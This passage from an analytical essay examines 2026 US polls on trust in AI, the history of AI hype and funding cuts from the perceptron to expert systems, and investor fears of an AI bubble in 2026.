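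The table adds figures from three of the polls: the March edition of Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the Gallup and Bentley University survey reported in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Negative answers | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
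| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | 1,397 | 55% expect more harm than good in their daily lives | 34% expect more good than harm |
| Gallup and Bentley | 4–11 May | 3,270 | Nearly 40% think AI does more harm than good | 9% |
| Annenberg | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | 39% expect a negative effect on the US over ten years | 18% expect a positive one |
| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 | 52% are more concerned than excited | 9% are more excited than concerned |
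| Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | 17% call AI "extremely bad" for society | 2% call it "extremely good" |

Negative answers outnumber positive ones in every survey, but the ratio is 1.6 to 1 in Quinnipiac's and 5.8 to 1 in Pew's. The ratios differ partly because Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% of people chose. Pew's ratio was about 2 to 1 when it first asked in 2021. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened this year after improving for two years, and that they worsened most among young adults.

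These results don't show whether people believe what a chatbot tells them, since people can fear AI because they think it is very capable. Young adults are the clearest case, as they are more pessimistic about AI than older people but also more willing to trust its information. In Annenberg's survey, 47% of people under 30 expected AI to affect the country badly, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. But in Quinnipiac's March poll, 26% of people born between 1997 and 2008 said they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time, compared with 15% of baby boomers and 6% of people born before 1946.

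### Trust in AI's answers

In March, Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults how much of the time they think they can trust the information AI generates. Almost all of the time was the answer of 3%, while 18% said most of the time, 49% only some of the time and 27% hardly ever. In November 2025, NORC had asked 1,090 adults for its *AI Adoption Report* (2026), "In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI?" Of these, 5% had a lot of trust, 45% some, 31% not much and 19% none.

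Quinnipiac's poll can be read as showing that a fifth of Americans trust AI, and NORC's as showing that half do. Most of the gap comes from how the pollsters grouped the answers. Close to half the people in each poll chose the lukewarm answer, and NORC counted them with those who trust AI a lot, while Quinnipiac counted them with those who hardly ever trust it. In both polls, very few people said they trust AI without reservation.

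"Only some of the time" may be a sensible answer about a tool that is often right and sometimes wrong. Harm depends on whether people can tell which answers are wrong, and a survey question about general trust can't measure that.

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* is a little more relevant. In July 2026, 5,154 adults judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. They got 48% right on average, and daily AI users got 49% right, although 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works. Guessing would give 50% if everyone had to answer. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, concludes that use "appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge".

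That is worrying, but it does not prove that people trust AI uncritically. Confident people may be quicker to take up AI, so the confidence could have come first. People who know little about how AI works can also still notice when it gets a fact about their own job wrong. The Rutgers survey did not use a probability sample, so Roser would have left it out.

Some answers to Quinnipiac's March poll suggest that people trust AI too little. Quinnipiac asked people to imagine an AI tool that had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would want to rely on the tool alone, 81% wanted both the tool and a human, and 14% wanted only the human. Wanting both is reasonable, since a doctor can catch some of the tool's mistakes and take responsibility for the result. But the 14% would give up the more accurate reader altogether. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that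 the public defers to machines, though people may act differently in a clinic than they tell an interviewer they would.

### What people think AI is

To connect the polls with humanlike language, we also need to know what people think AI is. People often struggle to say this directly, especially about a new technology, so *From tools to thieves* (2025) uses metaphors, which can reveal their perceptions. Its background discussion describes a divided public. Some people call AI a powerful tool, others see an assistant or companion they can trust with personal and professional problems, and many see a threat to their livelihood.

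Metaphors are less useful for explaining trust in AI when they already express an attitude toward it. A person who calls AI a thief is describing what they think it does and also saying they dislike it. If people who choose that metaphor trust AI less, part of the link exists because the metaphor already expresses distrust. "Companion" has the opposite problem because it already expresses trust. "Brain" would be more useful to study, since someone could find a synthetic brain either impressive or frightening.

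A more direct method is to ask people how much of a mind they think a system has. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, asked 529 people to rate ChatGPT alongside other beings. They rated its capacity for thinking above that of infants, animals and robots but below that of adults. They rated its capacity for experience, such as feelings, below that of everything except robots. Whether a news story used humanlike or computational terms made no difference to the ratings, much as Hou and colleagues found with their articles.

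Colombatto and colleagues make the same distinction between experience, such as emotions and consciousness, and intelligence, such as reasoning and planning. It matters for the critics' argument because someone who thinks a chatbot reasons well has a reason to believe its answers. Thinking that it has feelings may lead them to treat it more kindly, but gives them no better reason to accept its tax advice. A survey that measures only how "humanlike" AI seems would not separate experience from intelligence.

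Americans also seem to see limits to what AI can do by itself. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 28.9% of respondents thought generative AI could operate in the public's best interest, and 24.5% thought it was transparent about how it produces its output. The report treats these answers as signs that people see little agency in AI. But they may not be, since a system could be very independent and still act against the public interest.

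### Why a correlation leaves the cause open

If a survey finds that people who credit AI with more of a mind also trust it more, the belief may have caused the trust, as the critics suppose. But the trust may have come first, since someone who has had good answers from a chatbot for a year may conclude that it must be thinking. A liking for new technology could also have caused both, as with the correlation Cohn and colleagues found.

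NORC found that 80% of people who use AI daily in their personal lives have some or a lot of trust in its information, compared with 73% of weekly users, 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who never use it. NORC suggests that use and trust reinforce each other, but education could also explain the link. Graduates are more likely than people who left education after high school to use AI (78% against 50%) and to trust it (61% against 41%).

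The spread of AI allows a rough check. In April 2025, 14% of Americans used AI daily in their personal lives, 12% weekly, 23% occasionally and 51% never. By November the shares were 21%, 16%, 26% and 38%. If people who take up AI become as trusting as those who already use it that often, the share who trust it would be

April: 0.14 × 80 + 0.12 × 73 + 0.23 × 56 + 0.51 × 20 ≈ 43%

November: 0.21 × 80 + 0.16 × 73 + 0.26 × 56 + 0.38 × 20 ≈ 51%

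So trust should have risen by about eight points in seven months. NORC asked about trust only in November, but Quinnipiac University (2026) asked about it in both April 2025 and March 2026. Between those polls, the share of people who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, while the share who trusted information from AI most or almost all of the time went from 22% to 21%.

This suggests that starting to use AI doesn't by itself make people trust it much more. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the pollsters asked different questions, and bad news about AI could have offset an increase in trust. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, so researchers could use its data to check whether those who started using AI in between became more positive about it, but the published tables report only average changes.

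Correlations can also reverse when researchers compare countries instead of individuals. In Annenberg's survey of Americans, 29% of heavy AI users expected AI to have a good effect on the country, compared with 9% of non-users. But *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes what Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West", in which people in wealthy countries with many daily users tend to fear more for the future. A researcher with only the country figures might wrongly conclude that using AI makes people afraid of it.

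### Why firms and workers use AI

Bender and Inie's objection to overselling applies to organisations as well as individuals, and organisations have been adopting AI quickly. In December 2026 Fortune reported that, according to a Census Bureau survey, a quarter of American businesses were using AI, as were more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. In Gallup's figures for the third quarter of 2026, 53% of employees said they use AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they use it daily.

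The two sets of figures are compatible because large companies are a small share of firms but employ a large share of workers, and because employees can use a chatbot that their firm never bought. Estimates of daily use also differ. NORC had already found 23% in November 2025, when it asked how often people use AI at their workplace. Modest differences in who answers, or in what they count as AI, can therefore change the results as much as a year's growth does.

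We can't tell why people adopted AI from how many did, but employees' answers in the Rutgers survey offer some evidence. Among employed adults, 44% used AI for work, up from 32% in late 2024, and 31% said their job required it. If everyone whose job requires AI does use it, they make up about 70% of those who use it at work. Many of these people did not need to believe anything in particular about AI, because somebody else had decided they would use it.

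Ognyanova says people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us". This is a researcher's interpretation, not a set of survey answers, but none of the three reasons is a belief that AI resembles a person or a brain. Such a belief could still affect how useful people expect AI to be. A manager who thinks a model reasons like a nurse may expect it to be useful for sorting patients, while one who thinks of it as a text predictor might consider it only for drafting letters. Good test results could matter more than either view.

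The polls above sampled the public, so they can't be used to distinguish between these managers. Researchers would need to ask buyers what they believed about the system when they chose it, what tests they had seen, and what their competitors were doing. They would then need to follow the firms to see whether those whose buyers thought the system was more humanlike deployed AI with fewer checks. Asking managers only why they bought a system wouldn't be enough, since one who bought it because of the hype is likely to say that it saved money.

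The public doesn't seem keen on hasty deployment, so firms that deploy AI too early are going against public opinion. The Rutgers survey asked about decisions such as whom to hire, who gets a loan or parole, and which patients are treated first. Fewer than one in ten people would let AI make these decisions alone, and 45% to 54%, depending on the decision, wanted it kept out entirely. People were somewhat more open to AI as an assistant, which 34% would accept in hiring and 26% in parole decisions. Semafor reports that only 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly.

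### How wary people can still rely too much

Many people use AI despite being wary of it. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 51% of adults had used AI to research a topic, and 76% said they could trust its information only some of the time or hardly ever, so at least 27% must belong to both groups. One in five had used AI for medical advice, about the same as the share who trust its information most or almost all of the time.

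Such a person can be wary and still rely on AI too much. Suppose she asks a chatbot 20 questions a week and it gets two wrong. She trusts it only some of the time, so she checks a random half of its answers and, on average, catches one of the two errors. She truthfully tells a pollster that she is wary, but she still acts on about one wrong answer a week. If she checked only the answers that looked odd, she might do worse, because a chatbot's wrong answers can be fluent and confident.

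Surveys measure attitudes to AI in general, but general caution may have little influence when a user has to judge a particular answer, often in a hurry and without knowing the subject. Chen and colleagues' participants went along with most of the invented model's wrong answers. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports an experiment in which people put more trust in chatbots that were more conversational, even when the chatbots gave false information.

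Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, asked 297 people in an online survey what they had done with health information. Of the 63 who had used chatbots for it, 12 (19%) had cross-checked what the chatbot told them and 30 (48%) had followed its advice. Even if everyone who cross-checked also followed the advice, at least 18 of the 63 (29%) followed it without cross-checking.

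People followed advice from chatbots less often than advice from search engines, health websites, forums and social media, and they also checked it less often. The first finding fits the wariness in the polls, but the second doesn't. Perhaps some people ignored the advice and saw no need to check it. They rated the quality and trustworthiness of the information about the same whatever the source, so there is no sign that they held chatbots in especially high regard. With only 63 chatbot users, each percentage could easily be off by ten points, and these figures don't show how often the advice was wrong.

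Averages also hide the people most at risk. Only 3% of Americans say they can trust AI's information almost all of the time, but that is about eight million adults, and some of them may use a chatbot as more than a tool. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, about one in ten adults use chatbots for emotional support, and 5% told Quinnipiac they had used AI for companionship. Even if the public as a whole is sceptical, a few million people may rely on a chatbot for advice they would once have taken to a friend.

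At work, reliance on AI may depend even less on belief. An employee whose job requires AI may distrust every answer but have no time to check them all. Better wording in press releases would do little for that employee, who needs fewer answers to approve or more time to check them.

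## Past cycles of AI hype and funding cuts

Earlier booms are better evidence of whether overselling AI leads to an AI winter than experiments and surveys, which can't settle the question because a winter depends on what governments and companies do over many years. The cases that come up most often are the perceptron, machine translation, British AI research in the early 1970s, and the expert systems of the 1980s. For each one we need to know what people promised, whether a comparison with people or brains helped to sell it, what went wrong, and who withdrew how much money and why. Historians have recorded the reasons for the cuts better than the amounts.

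*Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) repeats the usual account that AI has had two winters, one from the mid-1970s to 1980 and one from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a column in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh accepts only the later one.

### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, introduced the perceptron in the laboratory's magazine as a machine that "senses, recognizes, remembers, and responds like the human mind" (Rosenblatt, 1958). He put a diagram of the perceptron next to one of the brain and wrote that the machine contradicted nothing then known about the nervous system. He conceded that one assumption, about how its units grew stronger with use, had no clearly identifiable counterpart in biology.

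The perceptron had light sensors connected at random to a set of association units. In a simple version, half of these units counted towards one answer and half towards the other, and the machine gave the answer with the stronger total signal. The active units for that answer then gained strength, so a trainer could teach the machine by forcing it to give the right answer for each picture. Rosenblatt calculated that a perceptron with 100 units for each answer would classify a new square or circle correctly 85% of the time after seeing 100 of each.

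He thought that such machines could in principle read handwriting and respond to spoken commands, and that later ones might translate speech, land aircraft and explore space. He also warned readers not to expect practical applications soon.

That warning had little effect on the newspapers. The US Office of Naval Research, which paid for the project, presented it to the press in July 1958. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) quotes the New York Times report that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The reporters had seen a simulation that correctly identified, in 97 of 100 trials, whether a square was on the left or the right. The New Yorker called the perceptron the first serious rival to the human brain. A Times headline, reproduced in Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine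 Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison*, read "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". Rosenblatt later complained that the popular press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds".

His sponsors were happier with the publicity. Marshall Yovits, who was responsible for the Navy's funding, told Olazaran that his office had welcomed it because a government organisation needs publicity to keep public support. So the brain comparison may have helped to bring in money before it did any damage. Such comparisons weren't unusual at the time. The same summer, the trade magazine Research & Engineering (1958) ran the headline "Thinking Computers Coming".

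In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines can't do. They traced the perceptron's popularity partly to "an image of the brain itself" as a loose network of simple devices. One of the limits is easy to prove. Suppose a unit has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and fires when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ

where w₁ and w₂ are adjustable weights and θ is a threshold. We want it to fire only when the inputs differ. It must stay silent when both are 0, so θ can't be negative. It must fire when only one of them is 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than θ. But then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2θ, and therefore greater than θ, so the unit also fires when both inputs are 1. No choice of weights works.

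An extra layer of units removes the problem. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, describes a later network that learned this task, though it needed 2,232 repetitions. Minsky and Papert's proofs covered only single-layer networks. They offered only an "intuitive judgement" that the extension to deeper networks would be sterile, but many readers took the book as proof that all neural networks were hopeless. Papert blames this misreading on the habits of the field and says more than half of the book describes what perceptrons can do. He also admits to some hostility, partly because he thought neural networks were wasting research money.

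Perceptron researchers were already having trouble getting funding before Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969, contrary to the popular story that Rosenblatt's exaggerations provoked a devastating book that ended the funding. A perceptron group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money in 1966. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before 1969. The book's arguments may have influenced sponsors before it was published, since Minsky had been making some of them at conferences for years.

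People who knew Rosenblatt give different reasons for the cuts. Denicoff says Rosenblatt wasn't offering a large practical benefit. Yovits remembers investigators losing interest in a device that worked in a simple way but seemed to have no future with the hardware of the time. Richard O'Brien, a colleague at Cornell, said after Rosenblatt's death in 1971 that Rosenblatt had once received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. He blamed the loss on the Mansfield Amendment, a provision in the Pentagon's 1970 budget that limited military funding to research with direct military relevance. O'Brien's figure is hard to reconcile with Denicoff's recollection that the Navy office had only $40,000 or $50,000 to offer, so the size of the cut is also uncertain.

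Rosenblatt's publicity probably still hurt him. Rival researchers resented it, and one called him "a press agent's dream". The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) backed several of these rivals. It could spend hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars on a project, but it never adopted Rosenblatt's.

### Machine translation

Military agencies were early sponsors of machine translation. In 1966 a scientific panel called ALPAC reported on the field's progress to the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA. The report was damning, and Haigh writes that American funding dried up afterwards, though he gives no figure for the cut.

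The link between disappointment and the withdrawal of funding is clearer for machine translation than for the perceptron, because the government bodies that wanted translations also sponsored the panel. Nobody needed a comparison with the brain to sell the idea or reject it, because a sponsor can judge a machine's translation against a human translator's without any opinion about how the brain handles language.

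### The Lighthill report and the disputed winter

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. According to Haigh, the council commissioned his report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, then the most important AI centre in the country. The report is usually said to have caused a collapse in British funding and made sponsors elsewhere more sceptical, but if Haigh is right, it was more a justification for a cut than its cause.

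Lighthill supported practical work on industrial automation and work that helped scientists analyse how the brain functions. He didn't object to comparing computers with brains, but he opposed funding the ambitious attempt to unite both kinds of work in a new science of machine intelligence. Haigh, drawing on the historian Jon Agar, argues that AI researchers had blurred the line between narrow achievements and general intelligence to make vast promises, and that this left them open to attack. An advertiser who uses a brain score to claim that a model thinks takes a similar risk.

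It is unclear how far the damage spread, or whether Lighthill caused any of it outside Britain. American funding changed at about the same time for political reasons. Congress was worried during the Vietnam era about the military's power over universities, and in 1973 it barred ARPA (now DARPA) from supporting work that wasn't directly related to military needs. Researchers who lost funding this way would have lost it even if they had described their programs modestly.

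Haigh also doubts that the field shrank. By his count, SIGART, the ACM's interest group for AI, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Its membership grew roughly 19% a year before the Lighthill report and 23% a year after it, while the whole ACM grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Mentions of "artificial intelligence" in Google's collection of books also rose through the 1970s, after stalling in the mid-1960s, a period historians usually call a golden age.

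These figures are good evidence that interest in AI didn't collapse, but they don't measure funding. If funding had stayed level while membership nearly tripled, funding per member would have fallen by about 65%. Haigh accepts that the few elite laboratories that had relied on ARPA may have suffered, which TWiT's summary of an interview with him calls a "frost". He thinks the idea of a general winter comes from these laboratories, whose members gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs.

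### Wishful mnemonics

During this disputed winter, Drew McDermott published a complaint about "wishful mnemonics", the hopeful names that programmers give to parts of a program. Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics* lists UNDERSTAND, GOAL, BELIEVE and KNOW as examples.

Ireson-Paine summarises McDermott's argument that AI had lost its self-discipline and would stay credible only if researchers stopped repeating mistakes caused by sloppy thinking, which McDermott admitted making himself. Another of these mistakes was to treat a list of the faults in one version of a program as if it were the next version. Other researchers then assume that someone has solved the problem, and leave it alone.

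A program could mislead people even without a misleading name. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his 1971 thesis, answered typed questions about a simulated table of coloured blocks. Its published dialogue was so impressive that textbooks reprinted it for decades. Winograd later said he had carefully scripted the dialogue and the program never worked reliably, even in its world of blocks.

Careful naming might have protected researchers from ridicule, but sponsors still wouldn't have known which methods were worth funding. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) describes an argument by Philip Agre, a critic trained in AI, that it is hard to distinguish a useful method whose story isn't new from a good story with no useful method behind it. Sponsors can therefore mistakenly fund the story, or abandon a good method when its story loses credibility. The perceptron may be an example of both mistakes.

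### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

The AI boom of the 1980s centered on expert systems, programs that apply explicit rules to a specialist problem, and had little to do with brains. To build one, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed experts, turned their answers into rules, ran the rules on test cases, and traced each mistake to the rule that caused it. Haigh's next column, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, describes how Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions.

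The term "expert system" compared programs with people's skill and didn't depend on any internal resemblance to brains. The AI textbooks of the time left out neural networks almost entirely. The word "expert" still misled people, much as the label UNDERSTAND did. Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, described meeting a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-system companies and thought the programs already contained everything a person knew.

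The best advertisement for expert systems was XCON, a working product that turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers into manufacturing instructions. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed it, and its first release had 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Senator puts investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985.

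Governments also funded AI, largely because they feared competition from Japan. One aim of Japan's Fifth Generation project was to let people use computers in ordinary language. Feigenbaum campaigned for a huge public programme in response, warning that Japan could overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. Britain started the Alvey project and Europe the ESPRIT programme. In 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, promising military uses such as self-driving vehicles. The plan relied on existing AI methods being ready for large-scale use once computers improved.

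### The warnings of 1984

At the 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Drew McDermott chaired a panel on whether the enthusiasm for AI would end badly. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records the discussion. McDermott imagined that five years later DARPA's vehicles would have failed, Japan would have given up, every startup would have closed and researchers would be renaming their projects to avoid the word AI. Some people already called this scenario the "AI Winter", by analogy with nuclear winter. McDermott thought that neither it nor a milder version was likely.

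The panel disagreed about whether disappointment would make people withdraw from AI. Schank dismissed the press as irrelevant and worried about large companies, which were setting up AI groups staffed by people with little training. When the groups produced too little, he expected company presidents to complain to senior Pentagon officials. John McDermott doubted that broken expectations would make people withdraw at all. He thought customers who discovered that a system made mistakes would learn its limits and keep using it, as long as enough systems were helpful.

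Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected some companies to fail but thought government funding would continue and probably increase. He had seen many military computing projects overrun or fail without the government losing interest. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University predicted a "dusk" instead of a winter. He thought machine translation had rested on too few ideas to be a fair comparison, and that AI was now sturdier.

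Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at Science, reported that the public hardly distinguished AI from computers in general, and that its fears were as exaggerated as its hopes. But nobody on the panel expected a public belief that computers had brains to cause a collapse. In Schank's view, public beliefs mattered much less than business from a few large buyers.

### How the boom ended

Drew McDermott's unlikely scenario turned out to be close to the truth. Haigh says the market for expert systems failed because most companies couldn't build the skills they needed to use them. The programs were meant to automate expertise, but their owners had to hire new experts to maintain them. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its systems. At $150,000 each, they would have cost about $9 million a year, which was easily justified by savings of $40 million. A company with smaller savings would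 have struggled to justify a similar team.

The systems also failed on problems their rules didn't cover, and they couldn't learn. Senator adds that they often automated only a small part of a job. A program that diagnosed diseases saved doctors little time, because diagnosis takes up little of a doctor's day. Makers of specialised AI computers lost their customers to cheaper general-purpose machines.

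DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987. Disappointing results from several Strategic Computing projects and the Reagan administration's budget cuts both contributed to the decision, although speech recognition had progressed well. The agency then shifted its focus to high-performance computing.

Haigh gives no total for the money lost, but reports that by 2010 books mentioned AI less than a third as often as at the peak. That decline was deeper and longer than any in the 1970s, though it may have been mainly British and American. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

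John McDermott was right that customers would become better informed, but many of them learned that the systems weren't worth the cost. This explanation is less dramatic than a burst bubble, and Haigh's comparison with relational databases supports it. Relational databases also began as a bold idea whose practicality was disputed, moved from university prototypes to startups, and won their inventors Turing Awards, the top prize in computing. They became standard in large companies because they were useful. But they weren't sold as replacements for experts, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of usefulness from the effect of humanlike promises.

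### What four cases can show about cause

The table compares how people sold each technology and why its funding fell.

| Case | Comparison with people or brains | Reasons people gave for the cuts | Known size of the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | Explicit comparison with the brain | Little practical pay-off, limited hardware, tighter rules on military research | Disputed |
| Machine translation | None needed, since sponsors wanted translations | Poor progress | No figure, but American funding dried up |
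| British AI research | Narrow programs as steps towards general intelligence | Lighthill's objection to a unified science of machine intelligence | Unclear beyond Edinburgh |
| Expert systems | Skill of human experts, but not the brain | High upkeep, brittle programs, disappointing military projects, budget cuts | No total |

AI funding can collapse even when the hype before it doesn't rely on comparing AI to the brain. The deepest collapse followed the expert systems boom, when AI researchers mostly ignored the brain.

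Comparisons with people and brains also don't guarantee a collapse in funding, even when the forecasts fail. In 1960 Herbert Simon, a founder of the symbolic approach to AI, predicted that machines would match the brain's problem-solving abilities within a decade. They didn't, but ARPA supplied about 75% of American AI funding for ten years from 1964, most of it for symbolic AI. Haigh notes in his slides that symbolic AI also assumed that the human brain works the same way. Rosenblatt's rivals in symbolic AI therefore made claims at least as large as his and kept their funding for longer.

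Olazaran gives a similar example from 1970, when Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. The article was mainly about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, and Olazaran thinks the publicity helped the researchers there get funding.

Comparing the perceptron to the brain may have made its fall worse. The comparison gave Minsky and Papert something to attack and may have cost Rosenblatt allies. But we can't test this, because there is no case of an equally limited machine described in plainer terms. Such a machine might also have lost its funding in the late 1960s, or might never have received any.

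The four cases are also not fully independent. The perceptron and machine translation depended on some of the same American agencies in the same decade, when growth in science funding was slowing, and changes in military policy affected AI again in the 1970s. There are at least as many possible causes as cases, so several explanations fit all four equally well. Historians of AI winters start from technologies that lost their funding. To estimate how often hype leads to a collapse, they would also have to count the oversold technologies that did well. Haigh notes that early forecasts for computer graphics, databases and communication between computers eventually came true.

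The perceptron's history suggests that a collapse doesn't always expose a false promise. Neural networks now read handwriting, follow spoken commands and translate speech, as Rosenblatt said they might. He was wrong about how soon, and a sponsor who withdrew because the claims sounded absurd would have abandoned the approach that eventually worked. It is hard to say whether the loss of funding delayed AI. Yovits doubted that more money would have helped Rosenblatt, since the hardware to build his machines didn't exist. Another of Haigh's columns, *Between the Booms*, describes how a loss of faith in the dominant approaches during the later winter made room for new ideas. Some neural network researchers spent those years working under other labels, such as machine learning.

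The old cases are also an imperfect guide to the present boom because, as Haigh points out in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, governments paid for most AI research in the twentieth century and investors pay for it now. In the 1970s, a change in military policy could end a programme whatever its results. Today's investors can withdraw their money for reasons that did not affect Navy funding, such as a fall in share prices.

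## Investment figures and the prospect of another AI winter

Companies invested about $1 billion in expert systems in 1985, a few years before the last AI winter. In 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on buildings and equipment, much of it for AI. Far more money could therefore be lost this time if AI disappoints investors. In November the share prices of many AI companies fell sharply, and some critics said the boom was over. But an AI winter is a lasting fall in funding, and share prices can fall for months without one.

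### The argument that the boom is ending

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has warned since August 2023 that generative AI might fail financially. His newsletter post of 13 November, *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), argues roughly as follows:

1. AI companies train similar models on similar data, so none of them can keep a lead for long.
2. They therefore compete on price, although training and running the models is expensive. The Claude 5.5 models alone reportedly cost $10 billion to develop.
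3. The models are too unreliable to give customers a good return.
4. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, finances many of the companies that depend on them, and it may stop.

Marcus added that over six months Nvidia's shares had fallen 29%, Oracle's 35%, and those of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, 54%. Three days later, in *Game over, man* (Marcus, 2026), he wrote that the bubble seemed to have popped.

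Step 4 depended on the recent resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, because Marcus expected the interim chief to finance fewer deals. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November, which weakened that part of the argument within ten days. Nvidia may still have to lend less, since a supplier can't support unprofitable customers forever.

Marcus's technical argument has held up less well than his financial one. In Hoffmann's 2025 interview *‘Not on the Best Path’*, Marcus said that LLMs had reached a "point of diminishing returns", which is hard to reconcile with their results in mathematics since then. But a model that can prove a famous theorem may still not save a call centre money, so step 3 could be right even if he was wrong about the technology.

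His timing is mixed too. Oracle's shares have fallen about 61% since he declared "peak bubble" in September 2025, but he admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. Others had raised the alarm by then, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who used the word "bubble" with reporters in August 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2025, *‘It’s almost tragic’*). Spending on data centres then rose for another year.

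Marcus argues from costs and competition, so he could be right whatever people call the models. CleanTechnica's *The Messaging Skills That Have Blown Up The AI Bubble*, an essay from August 2026, accepts that AI is useful but argues that investment has gone far beyond any likely return, partly because of four kinds of message. The first is personification, as promoters and their audience like to think of the tools as "human-like brains". The others are promises of utopia, talk of a magical black box that even engineers don't understand, and exaggerated claims of performance.

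The essay claims, about as directly as anyone does, that describing AI as brain-like feeds a bubble, but it offers no evidence that any investor paid more because of personification. It also compares AI with the early internet, which people promoted with promises of a better world but without the black-box story. Investors still inflated a huge bubble in internet shares, so a bubble can grow without anyone comparing the product to a brain.

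### What fund managers expect

Professional investors have also become more doubtful. From 6 to 12 November, Bank of America surveyed 169 participants who manage $461 billion, according to Eastmoney's *美银全球基金经理调查* (2026), a Chinese news report. Stringham's *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it* (2026) reports that a record net 38% thought companies were overinvesting, meaning that the share who said "too much" exceeded the share who said "too little" by 38 percentage points.

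The share of managers who named an AI bubble as the main risk to the world economy rose from 23% in October to 34%, according to Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026). The net share holding more technology stock than their benchmark fell from 37% to 12%, the largest monthly drop since June 2006. Huang resigned at about the time the survey closed, so his departure can't explain most of these answers.

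Another result sounds more alarming than it is. According to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026), 52% of managers expected at least one hyperscaler, a company that runs enormous data centres, to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. Suppose there are five such companies and each has a 14% chance of announcing a cut, independently of the others. Then

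P(at least one cut) = 1 − (1 − 0.14)⁵ ≈ 53%

A manager could therefore expect a cut somewhere while thinking that each individual company will probably avoid one. The companies' decisions are not independent, since they compete with each other and borrow from the same lenders, but a cut by any of them is still much more likely than a cut by a particular one. The cut could also be small. Microsoft had already reduced its plans for 2026 by $5 billion in October because suppliers were late.

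The managers weren't preparing for a collapse either. Only 3% predicted a recession, and as a group they held just 3.6% of their assets in cash. Bank of America's strategists saw euphoria ending but not much fear yet.

### Share prices, data centres and research

A share price reflects the profits that investors expect for many years ahead, so it can fall a long way while a company is still growing. A textbook formula shows why. If profits grow at a constant rate g, and investors want a return of r, then

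value of a share = next year's profit per share ÷ (r − g)

With a profit of $1, a required return of 10% and expected growth of 8%, a share is worth $50. If investors lower their growth forecast to 6%, its value halves to $25, even though profits are still expected to rise every year and nobody has cut spending.

Something like this may be happening to the companies that supply data centres. Jennifer Read's *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* reports a forecast by the bank UBS that growth in hyperscalers' capital spending will slow to 25% in 2027 and 6% in 2028. The four companies' spending would rise from about $730 billion to roughly $910 billion and then $970 billion. A chipmaker whose investors had counted on much faster growth could lose a good part of its value even in a year of record sales.

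News about one person also moved prices in November. Nvidia's shares rose 32% on the day Huang returned, adding more than $900 billion to its value, according to AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang's stunning Nvidia return sparks relief for battered AI trade* (2026). Morningstar's *AI Stocks Surge After Huang Returns to Nvidia* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq gained 6.9% that day, after its largest weekly point loss ever. Record point losses are more likely when an index is above 20,000. Doubts about AI remained after the rally, and on 27 November the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were still on course for their worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026).

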